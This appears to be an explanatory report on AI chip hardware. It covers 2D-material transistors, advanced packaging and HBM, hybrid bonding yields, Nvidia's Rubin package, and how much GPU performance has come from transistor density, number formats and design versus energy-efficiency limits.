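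In June 2026 imec, ASML and TSMC reported transistors of both types at a 50 nm pitch on a 300 mm wafer, with 94% of them working (James, 2026, *Post-silicon era gets closer*). This is an advance in manufacturing, but the gates were 28 nm long, nearly twice the length of those in TSMC's silicon CFETs. The test is therefore weak evidence of how these materials perform with very short gates, which are the reason for using them. The researchers also had to transfer pieces of material onto the wafer to combine both materials on it, which would be hard to do in volume.

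Growing the material directly on the wafer would be better, but good films can need growth temperatures above 800 °C. The p-type transistors still perform worse than the n-type, and metal contacts to both have too much resistance at the low voltages chips use. Chipmakers also lack a reliable way to add impurities, since the ion beams they use on silicon can ruin a sheet three atoms thick.

Silicon transistors work at smaller sizes than many researchers expected. At IEDM 2024, Intel showed a silicon nanosheet transistor with a 6 nm gate and a subthreshold swing close to the limit of 60 millivolts per decade. Lammers reported in Semiconductor Digest that electrons still moved freely in a sheet about 3 nm thick and slowed down only in thinner ones. The transistor needs more work because its drain still lowered the barrier that blocks current in the off state about twice as much as in TSMC's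 N2.

Koch and Patel think this result will delay two-dimensional materials, since no chipmaker will make such a difficult change while silicon still works. Many roadmaps had scheduled these materials for the 2030s. In Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age*, imec expected CFETs to use them eventually and planned a 0.2 nm node for 2036. Imec's May 2026 roadmap puts that node at around 2041, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026).

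## What can stacking and joining finished chips achieve?

Transistor density now rises slowly from one node to the next, while package size is growing much faster. TSMC plans to more than double the size of its largest packages by 2028. The reticle limit applies to each die, but a package can hold as many dies as its maker can connect, power and cool. AI accelerators already place logic dies side by side and stack memory dies. Stacking logic on logic is harder, mainly because of heat.

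### Side by side on a shared base

Chipmakers can mount several dies on an ordinary package substrate, the small circuit board under a chip. But the substrate's wires are wide and far apart, so few fit between two dies. As *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) explains, the longer links are also slower and use more energy.

TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) adds a finely wired layer, called an interposer, between the dies and the substrate. TSMC makes the interposers on a separate wafer and attaches the logic dies and memory stacks to them with tiny solder balls called microbumps. It then cuts the wafer into modules and solders each module to a substrate with larger bumps. Neighbouring dies exchange data through the interposer's short wires.

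The interposer is larger than the reticle limit, but this causes little difficulty because its wires are far wider than those on a die and the foundry can stitch several exposures together. Large silicon interposers are expensive, so some versions of CoWoS use cheaper organic material. CoWoS-L puts small silicon bridges only where dies need dense connections. Intel's rival method, EMIB, embeds such bridges in the substrate.

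Microbumps on an interposer are typically 40 to 45 micrometres (µm) apart, compared with about 130 µm for bumps on a substrate. That gives roughly eight times as many connections per square millimetre. Intel has tested bridges with bumps about 35 µm apart and is now trying 25 µm, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026). Below 25 µm, each bump contains so little solder that broken joints and short circuits become much more likely.

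### How HBM is built

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast because it has many wires. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires, each carrying up to 8 gigabits a second under the industry standard, as Business Wire reports. Together they deliver about 2 terabytes a second. An ordinary substrate has no room for that many wires per stack, so HBM needs an interposer or bridges.

To build a stack, the memory maker etches deep, narrow holes into each DRAM wafer, lines them with insulation and fills them with copper. It then grinds down the back of the wafer to expose the copper, which forms a vertical wire through the silicon called a through-silicon via (TSV). Finally, it stacks the thinned dies on a base die, which passes data between the memory and the processor.

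HBM4 stacks can have 4, 8, 12 or 16 memory dies, and the largest hold 64 gigabytes, according to Flaherty's *HBM4 standard doubles channel count for AI boost*. Taller stacks need thinner dies, and more dies must be attached successfully. The standard limits the height to 775 µm, so a 16-high stack has about 46 µm for each die and its bumps. If 99% of attachments succeed, 89% of 12-high stacks work, but only 85% of 16-high stacks do.

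### Bonding copper to copper

Hybrid bonding replaces solder with direct contact between copper pads. Manufacturers must first polish the two surfaces until they vary by no more than about 0.2 nm, roughly the width of an atom. The insulation around the pads sticks on contact. The copper starts a few nanometres below the surface, and heating the dies to 200–300 °C makes it expand until the pads meet and join. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) notes that one particle smaller than a micrometre can hold the surfaces apart across many pads.

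TSMC calls its version SoIC. Without solder to spread sideways, the contacts can be much closer together:

| Connection | Pitch | Contacts per square mm, in a square grid |
|---|---|---|
| Bumps on a package substrate | 130 µm | 59 |
| Microbumps on an interposer | 45 µm | 490 |
| TSMC SoIC, 2023 | 9 µm | 12,000 |
| TSMC SoIC, 2025 | 6 µm | 28,000 |
| TSMC SoIC, planned for 2029 | 4.5 µm | 49,000 |

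The density of connections also depends on which way the dies face. In face-to-face bonding, the wired sides of both dies meet directly. In face-to-back bonding, signals have to go through TSVs in the lower die, which take up space among its transistors. Broadcom, which designs chips for other companies, gives figures of 14,000 signals per square millimetre for face-to-face bonding and 1,500 for face-to-back, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6-micron pitches today*.

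More contacts also mean more chances to fail. An 800 square mm die with microbumps 45 µm apart has about 395,000 of them. If one in 10 million fails, 96% of the dies bond successfully. At a 6 µm pitch, the same die has 22 million contacts, and matching that yield requires a failure rate below one in 560 million. Applied Materials and EV Group reported a 98% yield for chains of 20 million links at a pitch of 0.45 µm, which implies a lower failure rate of about one per billion links. But at that pitch, 20 million contacts cover only about 4 square mm.

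Bonding whole wafers allows the finest pitches because the machine aligns the two wafers only once, but a bad die on either wafer ruins the die bonded to it. Placing dies one at a time lets the foundry choose tested dies of different sizes, but it is slower and less precise.

AMD's MI300 accelerators combine the two methods, with hybrid-bonded compute and input/output dies inside a CoWoS package. Adoption has otherwise been cautious. Fujitsu's Monaka processor, due in volume in 2027, still uses a 9 µm pitch. TSMC's schedule has also slipped. AnandTech listed a 4.5 µm pitch for 2026 and 3 µm for 2027 in *TSMC's 3D Stacked SoIC Packaging Making Quick Progress*, but TSMC now expects 4.5 µm in 2029.

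### Smaller dies and yield

Dividing a large die into smaller ones can reduce waste, but only if the foundry tests them before joining them. With 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, the simple yield model gives:

- e^(−0.1 × 8) = 45% for a die of 8 square cm
- e^(−0.1 × 4) = 67% for a die of 4 square cm

If the foundry paired the smaller dies without testing them, both would work 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67), the same as one large die. With testing, it can discard a bad die and keep a good one. Eight square cm of working silicon then takes 11.9 square cm of wafer instead of 17.8, a saving of a third.

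Assembly failures offset part of the gain. *Cost-Aware Exploration for Chiplet-Based Architecture with Advanced Packaging Technologies* (2022) models this by dividing the total cost of the parts by the chance that every bond succeeds. A late failure is expensive because it wastes every good die already in the package.

Suppose a package needs 16 square cm of logic and eight HBM stacks, and each attachment succeeds 99% of the time:

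| | Two 8 square cm dies | Four 4 square cm dies |
|---|---|---|
| Die yield | 45% | 67% |
| Parts to attach | 10 | 12 |
| Assembly yield | 90% | 89% |
| Logic wafer area per working package | 39 square cm | 27 square cm |

The smaller dies still save almost a third, but they need extra circuits to communicate with each other. If those circuits make each die 10% larger, the area rises to 31 square cm and the saving falls to 22%.

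Tests also pass some faulty dies by mistake, and *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) accounts for them. If the test is right 99% of the time, about 0.5% of the 4 square cm dies that pass are faulty, so about 2% of four-die packages contain at least one faulty die.

Real accelerators gain less from smaller dies than this model predicts, because spare units already make many defective large dies usable. That may help explain why Nvidia still makes its dies about as large as possible.

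### Inside a Rubin package

Nvidia counts 12 chips in each Rubin package. Two are compute dies of around 800 square mm each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. Eight are HBM4 stacks, as Wccftech reports. The other two probably handle input and output, since TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* said before the launch that Rubin would have separate input/output dies made on an older process.

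| Part of the package | Rubin |
|---|---|
| Compute dies | 2, with a total area of about 1,600 square mm |
| Other logic dies | 2, probably for input and output |
| HBM4 | 8 stacks of 12 memory dies, each stack on a base die |
| Memory capacity | 288 GB, or 36 GB per stack |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 terabytes a second |
| Interposer | about 4 reticles, or 3,400 square mm |

The interposer size also comes from TweakTown's report, which gave the size of Blackwell's as 3.3 reticles. A Rubin contains 108 pieces of silicon, counting every memory and base die separately. If each die in the HBM stacks covers about 120 square mm, the stacks contain roughly 12,500 square mm of silicon, nearly eight times as much as the compute dies.

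Rubin's two compute dies communicate over Nvidia's NV-HBI link. Its memory bandwidth is 19.2 terabytes a second, lower than the "up to 22" that Nvidia gave in July. Each of the 2,048 data wires per stack must still carry about 9.4 gigabits a second, more than the HBM4 standard's 8.

According to the specifications, Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s in NVFP4 is a sparse figure, which counts some multiplications that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero. Nvidia lists 35 petaFLOP/s for training, which excludes skipped multiplications. At that rate, Rubin can perform about 1,800 operations for each byte that arrives from memory, or 2,600 at the sparse rate.

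Shorter wires reduce the power needed to move this much data. At Rubin's memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes a second, each picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) spent per bit adds 154 watts. Intel and the packaging company SPIL placed an SRAM die directly beneath a logic die and reported 0.24 picojoules per bit, which would come to 37 watts at that bandwidth.

### How large packages may become

TSMC (2026) is now producing CoWoS packages of 5.5 reticles and plans much larger ones:

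| Year | Size in reticles | Area | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5 | 4,700 square mm | up to 12 HBM stacks |
| 2027 | 9.5 | 8,200 square mm | 12 HBM stacks |
| 2028 | 14 | 12,000 square mm | about 10 large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks |
| 2029 | more than 14 | more than 12,000 square mm | up to 24 HBM stacks |

The 2027 entry and the HBM counts for 2026 and 2029 come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. TSMC says its yield on the 5.5-reticle version exceeds 98%, compared with 90% in the worked example. It also plans a 40-reticle system called SoW-X for 2029, with about half the area of a 300 mm wafer.

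Round wafers are a poor fit for such large rectangles. A wafer has the area for fewer than six 14-reticle interposers, and its curved edge reduces the number further. Several companies are therefore developing rectangular panels. Intel has shown a test package 240 mm on a side, equivalent to about 67 reticles, but Ahmad and colleagues saw that the sample was badly warped.

### Warping

Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree of warming, while an organic substrate expands by roughly 15. The solder joining them solidifies while still hot, and the two materials then shrink by different amounts as they cool. Over a length of 100 mm, cooling from 260 °C to room temperature would shrink the substrate by nearly 0.3 mm more than the silicon, which is twice the usual distance between solder bumps. Because the solder holds the layers together, the package bends and some bumps may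 lose contact.

The chip company Lightmatter found that an interposer of about 2,100 square mm, smaller than Rubin's, bent by 59 µm at soldering temperature, enough to endanger the joints. Lightmatter used a magnetic fixture to hold the substrate flat and reported an electrical assembly yield above 95%.

Difficulties of this kind may already have changed Nvidia's plans. Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, was to combine four compute dies and 16 HBM stacks. Doubling Rubin's layout would require a package of about eight reticles, well above the size TSMC makes today. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cancelled this version over manufacturing concerns and would use two compute dies instead. The report is unofficial, but it is a reason to be cautious about the dates for much larger packages.

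### Heat and power in a stack

Stacking two logic dies doubles the heat under each square millimetre of the cooler. If two 800 square mm dies use 500 watts each, they produce about 0.6 watts per square mm side by side and 1.25 when stacked. The die farther from the cooler runs hotter because its heat has to pass through the other die and the bond between them.

Power has to come from the opposite direction, so the upper die's current passes through TSVs in the lower die, which take up space that could hold transistors. Monaka avoids the worst of both problems by putting SRAM, which uses less power than busy logic, underneath its processor cores. *Network Design for Wafer-Scale Systems with Wafer-on-Wafer Hybrid Bonding* describes a similar arrangement for bonded wafers, with all the GPUs on the wafer next to the cooler and only wiring on the other. According to the paper, two layers of computing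 should become practical within a few years if cooling or energy efficiency improves.

Placing HBM on top of a GPU would shorten the wires to memory, but the GPU's heat would pass through the memory, and DRAM loses its charge faster when hot. imec simulated such a design and found a peak GPU temperature of 141.7 °C, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM on GPU architectures*. A combination of changes, including removing the HBM's base dies, cooling both sides and halving the GPU's clock speed, reduced this to 70.8 °C. Halving the clock speed slowed training by 28%. imec calculated that the design would still do more computing per unit of package area than a GPU with memory beside it, but it hasn't built the design.

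Hybrid bonding can help heat leave a memory stack because it removes the bumps and the filler around them. In Samsung's tests, it cut thermal resistance within the HBM by about 12%. When the rest of the cooling system was included, the improvement was only 3.5% with air cooling and 7.7% with liquid cooling.

Bringing the coolant closer to the silicon makes a larger difference. TSMC formed tiny pillars on the backs of test dies and ran water between them, which removed 5.3 kilowatts of heat at 8 litres a minute. A conventional lid and cold plate removed only about 2 kilowatts at 1 to 2 litres a minute, and increasing the flow beyond 4 litres a minute didn't help because the material between the chip and the plate limited heat transfer. Microsoft etched channels into a working Nvidia GPU and halved the package's thermal resistance. Over six months, it recorded nine possible clogs in about 4,370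 observations.

Power delivery is becoming harder even without stacked logic. A conventional silicon bridge blocks the direct path from the substrate, so current must spread sideways to reach the circuits above. Intel's newer EMIB-T bridges have TSVs that carry power straight up, which Intel says reduces voltage loss by 68–80%.

### More computing per package, or per wafer?

A larger package performs more operations per second mainly because it contains more silicon. TSMC projects that one package in 2029 could have 48 times as many compute transistors as a high-end package in 2024. Denser processes account for a factor of four. The remaining factor of 12 comes from using 24 compute dies instead of two, so each package also needs 12 times as many compute dies from the foundry. The projection also assumes stacked logic, without which the total would be about half as large.

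The reported change to Rubin Ultra, from four dies per package to two, would barely affect the total FLOP/s from each wafer. A wafer with 38 working Rubin dies can supply 19 two-die packages, or nine four-die packages with two dies left over. Each four-die package would be twice as fast, but there would be about half as many. In April, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) reported that TSMC's overall wafer plans were unchanged.

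Packaging can still get more computing out of each leading-edge wafer, but the gain is much smaller than the growth in package size suggests. Using smaller dies and testing them before they are joined wastes less silicon, as in the example above. Designers can also move circuits that gain little from a new node onto cheaper wafers. For instance, Monaka's processor cores use TSMC's 2 nm process, while the SRAM dies beneath them use 5 nm.

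Nvidia could do something similar with its memory circuits. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that about 16% of Rubin's GPU die area is used to connect to HBM. The chip designer Marvell says a custom base die could reduce the area of these circuits by about 60%, which would free nearly 10% of a Rubin die for arithmetic or cache. Nvidia plans to use custom HBM in Feynman, a later GPU generation, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (2026). Marvell's base die also needs an advanced logic process, so part of the demand for silicon would move to other wafers.

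Faster connections also reduce the time that arithmetic units spend waiting for data. If this raised their average use from 40% to 50%, chips from the same wafers would do 25% more useful work at the same rated FLOP/s.

A forecast of total AI compute would therefore count the extra silicon twice if it multiplied the number of logic wafers by the growth in FLOP/s per package. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* avoids this by tracking logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and HBM separately. Any one of them can run short while the others are plentiful.

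## How much AI performance comes from denser transistors?

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin reaches 35 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, which is 112 times as fast. Denser transistors account for a factor of only 3.2. The remaining factor of 35 came from more silicon, shorter numbers, faster clocks and better design, and some of those gains will be hard to repeat.

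### From the A100 to Rubin

The figures below come from NVIDIA (2020) for the A100, NVIDIA (2022) for the H100, and the company's later specifications for Blackwell and Rubin. All speeds are dense, meaning they count only multiplications the chip actually performs.

| | A100 | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | N7 | 4N | 4NP | 3 nm |
| Transistors | 54 billion | 80 billion | 208 billion | 336 billion |
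| Compute dies | one, 826 square mm | one, 814 square mm | two, near the reticle limit | two, about 800 square mm each |
| 16-bit petaFLOP/s | 0.31 | 0.99 | – | 4 |
| 8-bit petaFLOP/s | – | 2 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit petaFLOP/s | – | – | 10 | 35 |
| Maximum power | 400 W | 700 W | 1,200 W | – |

NVIDIA also advertises sparse speeds, which are usually twice the dense speeds. On the A100, they apply only if two of every four weights are zero, so that the chip can skip those multiplications. Developers had to prune and retrain a model to get that pattern, and nobody did, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026). Rubin can instead discard half of certain intermediate results while a model runs, but NVIDIA has published no data on how this affects accuracy. Mixing sparse and dense figures is misleading. The H100's sparse 8-bit speed is nearly 13 times the A100's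 dense 16-bit speed, but the H100 is only 3.2 times as fast when both chips run dense 16-bit arithmetic.

That 3.2-fold gain came with only 1.5 times as many transistors, on a slightly smaller die. NVIDIA builds its GPUs from repeated blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with four Tensor Cores. The H100 has 132 of them instead of 108, and each does twice as many multiplications per clock cycle. The clock also runs faster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* gives 1.41 gigahertz for the A100, while Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give 1.83 for the H100. Together, these changes explain the whole gain:

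1.22 (more SMs) × 2 (more work per SM) × 1.3 (faster clock) = 3.2

NVIDIA was able to more than double the arithmetic per cycle with about 50% more transistors because multipliers take up little of the chip. Ho and colleagues estimate that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors. The H100 has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs in a cycle. Most of them store data, move it, control the work or handle other number formats.

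The faster clock comes partly from the newer process, as NVIDIA says, but the H100 also uses up to 75% more power. Its 16-bit speed per watt is only 1.8 times the A100's.

Most of Blackwell's speedup over the H100 came from adding a second die. Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic and has 2.6 times as many transistors, so it does no more 8-bit work per transistor. Blackwell Ultra, a later version, has the same 208 billion transistors and the same 8-bit speed, but NVIDIA raised its 4-bit speed from 10 to 15 petaFLOP/s.

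Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in 8-bit arithmetic, with 1.6 times as many transistors in about the same area. It has 224 SMs, compared with 160 in a full Blackwell Ultra, and NVIDIA doubled the work each Tensor Core does per cycle. Together, these changes account for a factor of 2.8. The remaining factor of 1.25 is probably clock speed. NVIDIA doesn't list Rubin's clock speed, but if each SM has as many ordinary 32-bit units as a Blackwell SM, Rubin's 32-bit performance implies a clock of about 2.3 gigahertz.

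| Step | Gain in the same format | From more silicon | From denser transistors | From clock speed and design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 (16-bit) | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| H100 to Blackwell (8-bit) | 2.5 | about 2.0 | about 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Blackwell to Rubin (8-bit) | 3.5 | about 1.0 | about 1.6 | 2.2 |
| All three steps | 28 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit and then to 4-bit numbers raised the gain from 28-fold to 112-fold. Because the factors multiply, counting doublings compares them more fairly. Of the 6.8 doublings in a 112-fold gain, 2.2 came from clock speed and design, 2.0 from shorter numbers, 1.7 from denser transistors and 1.0 from more silicon. Density therefore contributed about a quarter of the doublings.

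This split understates the contribution of density in one respect, because smaller transistors also use less energy. Without that saving, the extra arithmetic would have needed far more power. The gains from number format and design are also hard to separate, because NVIDIA has devoted more of each new chip to short formats. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only 12.8 times as fast as the A100.

### Speed per chip, per watt and per dollar

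From the A100 to Rubin, the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's accelerators grew about 1.5-fold a year. The growth was about 2.2-fold a year if we include the move to 4-bit numbers.

Speed per watt has grown more slowly. Ho and colleagues cite work by Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, who found that the energy efficiency of GPUs in 32-bit calculations doubled about every 2.7 years, or grew about 1.3-fold a year.

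Speed per dollar has also risen more slowly than speed per accelerator, because each new accelerator costs more. In his 2026 interview, Patel put the cost of owning and running an H100 at about $1.40 an hour. Ibarra and colleagues give $1.84 for Blackwell and $3.57 for Rubin. At those costs, a dollar buys about 1.9 times as much dense 8-bit arithmetic on Blackwell as on the H100, and about 1.8 times as much on Rubin as on Blackwell. From the H100 to Rubin, speed per dollar rose 3.4-fold, while speed per accelerator rose almost ninefold.

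### What shorter numbers give up

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a mantissa that holds its digits. One of the H100's two 8-bit formats uses four bits for the exponent and three for the mantissa. The other uses five and two, which gives it a wider range but less precision.

Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, a sixteenth as many as a 16-bit one. Chips speed up by less than 16-fold because the wires and memory that carry the numbers shrink only fourfold, in proportion to the number of bits.

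Four bits can represent only 16 values, so NVFP4 gives each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale. The scale raises the average to 4.5 bits per number. NVIDIA says accuracy is often within about 1% of that with 8-bit numbers.

Number formats can't shrink much further, because a 2-bit number has only four possible values. Rubin supports 3-bit weights, but each one is an index into a table of eight 8-bit values, and the chip does the multiplication in 8 bits. This saves memory without raising the peak speed. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 1,090 gigabytes in this format and need four Rubin packages. In a standard 4-bit format, they would take up about 1,490 gigabytes and need six.

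### Why on-chip memory has nearly stopped shrinking

Logic circuits have kept shrinking partly because designers found ways to build them with fewer fins and less room for wiring. The densest SRAM cells already had one fin per transistor, so designers couldn't shrink them the same way. TSMC's densest SRAM cell covered 0.021 square micrometres at 5 nm and was the same size in N3E, the company's main 3 nm process.

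Random variation makes it hard to shrink the cell in other ways. An SRAM cell has to keep its value when the chip reads it but change easily when the chip writes to it, so the strengths of its six transistors have to stay in balance. Small differences between transistors matter more as the transistors get smaller. The H100's 50-megabyte main cache has about 400 million cells, so if one in a million were too unbalanced to work, 400 would fail. Chips include spare cells to replace bad ones, but the spares take up space too.

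Nanosheets have improved SRAM density somewhat, to 38.1 megabits per square millimetre. At that density, a die at the reticle limit containing only SRAM would hold about 4 gigabytes, compared with 288 gigabytes in Rubin's HBM.

AI chips gain arithmetic speed faster than they gain nearby memory. From the A100 to the H100, 16-bit speed rose 3.2-fold, while the main cache grew only from 40 to 50 megabytes. The H100 therefore has about 40% as much cache per unit of speed as the A100, so software has to reuse each number more often before fetching another from HBM.

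Reading data from DRAM takes far more energy than computing with it. Ho and colleagues list about 5 picojoules to read one bit from DRAM and 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, as much as about 530 operations. A denser process can further reduce the energy used for arithmetic while leaving most of the energy used for DRAM reads unchanged.

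### Could older factories make AI chips?

If so much of the gain comes from design, chipmakers might be able to manufacture modern designs using an older process. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this possibility in an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. TSMC's original 7 nm process doesn't need EUV, so the factories that run it could add to the supply of AI chips if EUV machines ran short.

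Dwarkesh Patel compared the A100's 312 teraFLOP/s with a little over 1,000 for Blackwell in the same 16-bit format. Part of that threefold gain came from design improvements, which Nvidia could reproduce at 7 nm, so the manufacturing process seemed to matter little. He guessed that a 7 nm wafer might be worth about half as much as a newer one, and that reviving the old factories might supply another 50 or 100 gigawatts of chips.

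The threefold figure looks too low. Blackwell's dense 8-bit speed is 5 petaFLOP/s, so its 16-bit speed is probably about 2.5 petaFLOP/s. That is eight times the A100's 16-bit speed, or four times per die.

Dylan Patel's main objection was that FLOP/s don't account for data movement. Large models run on many chips at once. DeepSeek, for example, served one of its models on groups of 160 GPUs. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. If chips were less dense, the same model would have to be split across more of them, so more data would have to move over the slower connections.

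For example, he compared Hopper, the H100's generation, with Blackwell. When they serve 8-bit models at 100 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), Blackwell performs about 20 times better, although its FLOP/s are only two or three times higher. Epoch AI's index of inference capacity, which includes memory and communication between chips, also suggests that FLOP/s miss a lot. For AI agents, that capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

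Hopper and Blackwell use nearly the same manufacturing process, as Dylan Patel pointed out, so denser transistors can't explain most of the 20-fold gap. Most of it came from better design, packaging and networking. Patel agreed that Nvidia could use some of these improvements at 7 nm, including larger packages, but not all of them.

Transistor density gives a rough estimate of how much computing a 7 nm version of Rubin could provide. The A100 has about 66 million transistors per square millimetre and Rubin about 210 million. If each transistor did the same work at the same clock speed, a 7 nm wafer would provide 31% as much computing as a Rubin wafer. At the A100's slower clock speed, it would provide 19%. Dwarkesh Patel's illustrative figure of 150,000 wafers a month at 7 nm would then be equivalent to between 29,000 and 47,000 Rubin wafers at 3 nm, before counting any loss from moving data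 between more dies.

Those 7 nm chips would also use about 1.8 times as much energy per operation as Rubin, assuming that halving a transistor's area at a fixed voltage cuts its power by 30%. So 100 gigawatts of 7 nm chips would do the work of about 55 gigawatts of Rubins. Each unit of computing would also need more than three times as much packaged silicon.

Still, 7 nm wafers could add to total AI compute without taking any EUV capacity from newer chips. Dylan Patel thought this might happen if demand for computing justified the cost and the electricity.

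### Where a chip's energy goes

A chip uses most of its energy to charge and discharge tiny capacitors. A transistor's gate is one, and so is every wire. Setting a wire to 1 fills it with charge from the power supply, and setting it back to 0 drains that charge to ground. Each full cycle turns this much energy into heat:

**energy = capacitance × voltage²**

A typical wire has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has around 240 nm of wire to charge for each transistor that switches. Charging that length of wire to 0.7 volts takes about 24 attojoules, or billionths of a billionth of a joule. Halving the voltage would cut the energy to about 6 attojoules.

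Wires have limited chip performance more as transistors have shrunk. A smaller transistor has less capacitance, but a wire's capacitance per centimetre has barely changed in more than a decade. Making the wire thinner raises its resistance and slows the signal. Better insulation around the wire would help, but many of the best insulators are too brittle to survive manufacturing.

Ho and colleagues calculate that a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts through leakage if it used older flat transistors, each leaking 10 nanoamps. With a published figure for low-leakage FinFETs, the total falls to about 0.01 watts, so they leave leakage out of their estimate.

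### How much efficiency is left

Ho and colleagues asked how far the energy efficiency of ordinary digital chips could rise. For transistors, they started from the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can produce, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A reliable switch needs at least ten times as much, so they assumed between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. They also assumed that a 4-bit operation takes between 30 and 3,000 switches, depending on how much control circuitry goes with the multiplier.

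For wires, they used these ranges:

| Quantity | Most efficient | Least efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per centimetre | 0.2 pF | 2 pF |
| Average length of a wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and added up the energy used by transistors and wires. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. If energy rises with the square of a number's length in bits, this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performed about 1.4 × 10¹², so the limit was about 207 times higher.

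The estimate of the remaining gain has a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

The result depends heavily on the assumed voltage. The model's range is centered on about 0.24 volts on a logarithmic scale. According to some of the research that Ho and colleagues cite, practical circuits need at least 0.5 volts, at which the wires would use about four times as much energy. Ignoring leakage also seems optimistic at the low end of the range, because even an ideal transistor running on 0.1 volts carries only about 46 times as much current when on as when off.

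The estimate also excludes other circuit designs, such as reversible circuits. These recover most of the charge instead of draining it to ground, but they would require a major redesign of today's chips.

Nvidia has used only a little of the headroom in energy efficiency since the H100. In dense 8-bit arithmetic, the H100 performs 2.9 trillion operations per joule and Blackwell 4.2 trillion. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubins, which works out at 7 trillion operations per joule even with cooling and networking included, or 2.4 times the figure for the H100 chip alone.

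This may overstate Rubin's performance, because the data centre relies on a power management system that lets it fit up to 40% more GPUs. The system runs the GPUs at more efficient settings, so they may not all reach peak speed at once. With 40% fewer GPUs per megawatt than the system allows, the figure would be about 4.2 trillion, or 1.5 times the H100's.

The fairer comparison would remove only the GPUs that the system makes room for, leaving about 5 trillion, or 1.75 times the H100's figure.

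A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings, and on these figures Nvidia has achieved about one of them. At the past rate of one doubling every 2.7 years, the rest would take until the mid-2040s. If the true limit is five times lower, Nvidia would reach it in the late 2030s.

The remaining gain looks larger in 4-bit arithmetic. The Rubin data centre performs at most 14 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, and the estimated limit is more than 300 times that. The gain looks larger because Ho and colleagues assumed that halving a number's length cuts the energy per operation to a quarter, while on Nvidia's chips halving the length only doubles the speed.

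A limit on energy efficiency would eventually limit how far the price of computing could fall. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023. If chips became much cheaper, electricity would make up most of the cost of computing, and only better efficiency or cheaper power could reduce it.

### The 2022 forecast of when GPU progress would end

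Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, was an earlier attempt to find the limit. They studied 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores, the GPU's basic arithmetic units, explained almost all the progress in speed.

They extended both trends until each reached a limit. Transistors would stop shrinking between about 0.7 and 3 nm, most likely around 2030. Designers could then fit in more cores until about 2033 by using fewer transistors per core. The model predicted that progress would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 teraFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic without Tensor Cores.

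Rubin reaches 130 teraFLOP/s on that measure, which is already above the bottom of the range. The A100 reached 19.5 teraFLOP/s, so speed has doubled about every 2.2 years. At that pace, GPUs would reach the top of the range around 2032 or 2033, within the forecast period.

Rubin's total performance fits the forecast better than its design does. Rubin has two dies, and each provides about 65 teraFLOP/s, hardly more than the 60 that Nvidia first announced for the H100. The model also predicted that the number of transistors per core would fall towards a minimum of a few million or less. Instead, it has risen from about 5 million in the H100 to nearly 12 million in Rubin, if Rubin's SMs have the same number of cores as Blackwell's. Nvidia used the extra transistors mostly for features the forecast left out, such as Tensor Cores, which make Rubin 270 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in ordinary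 32-bit arithmetic.

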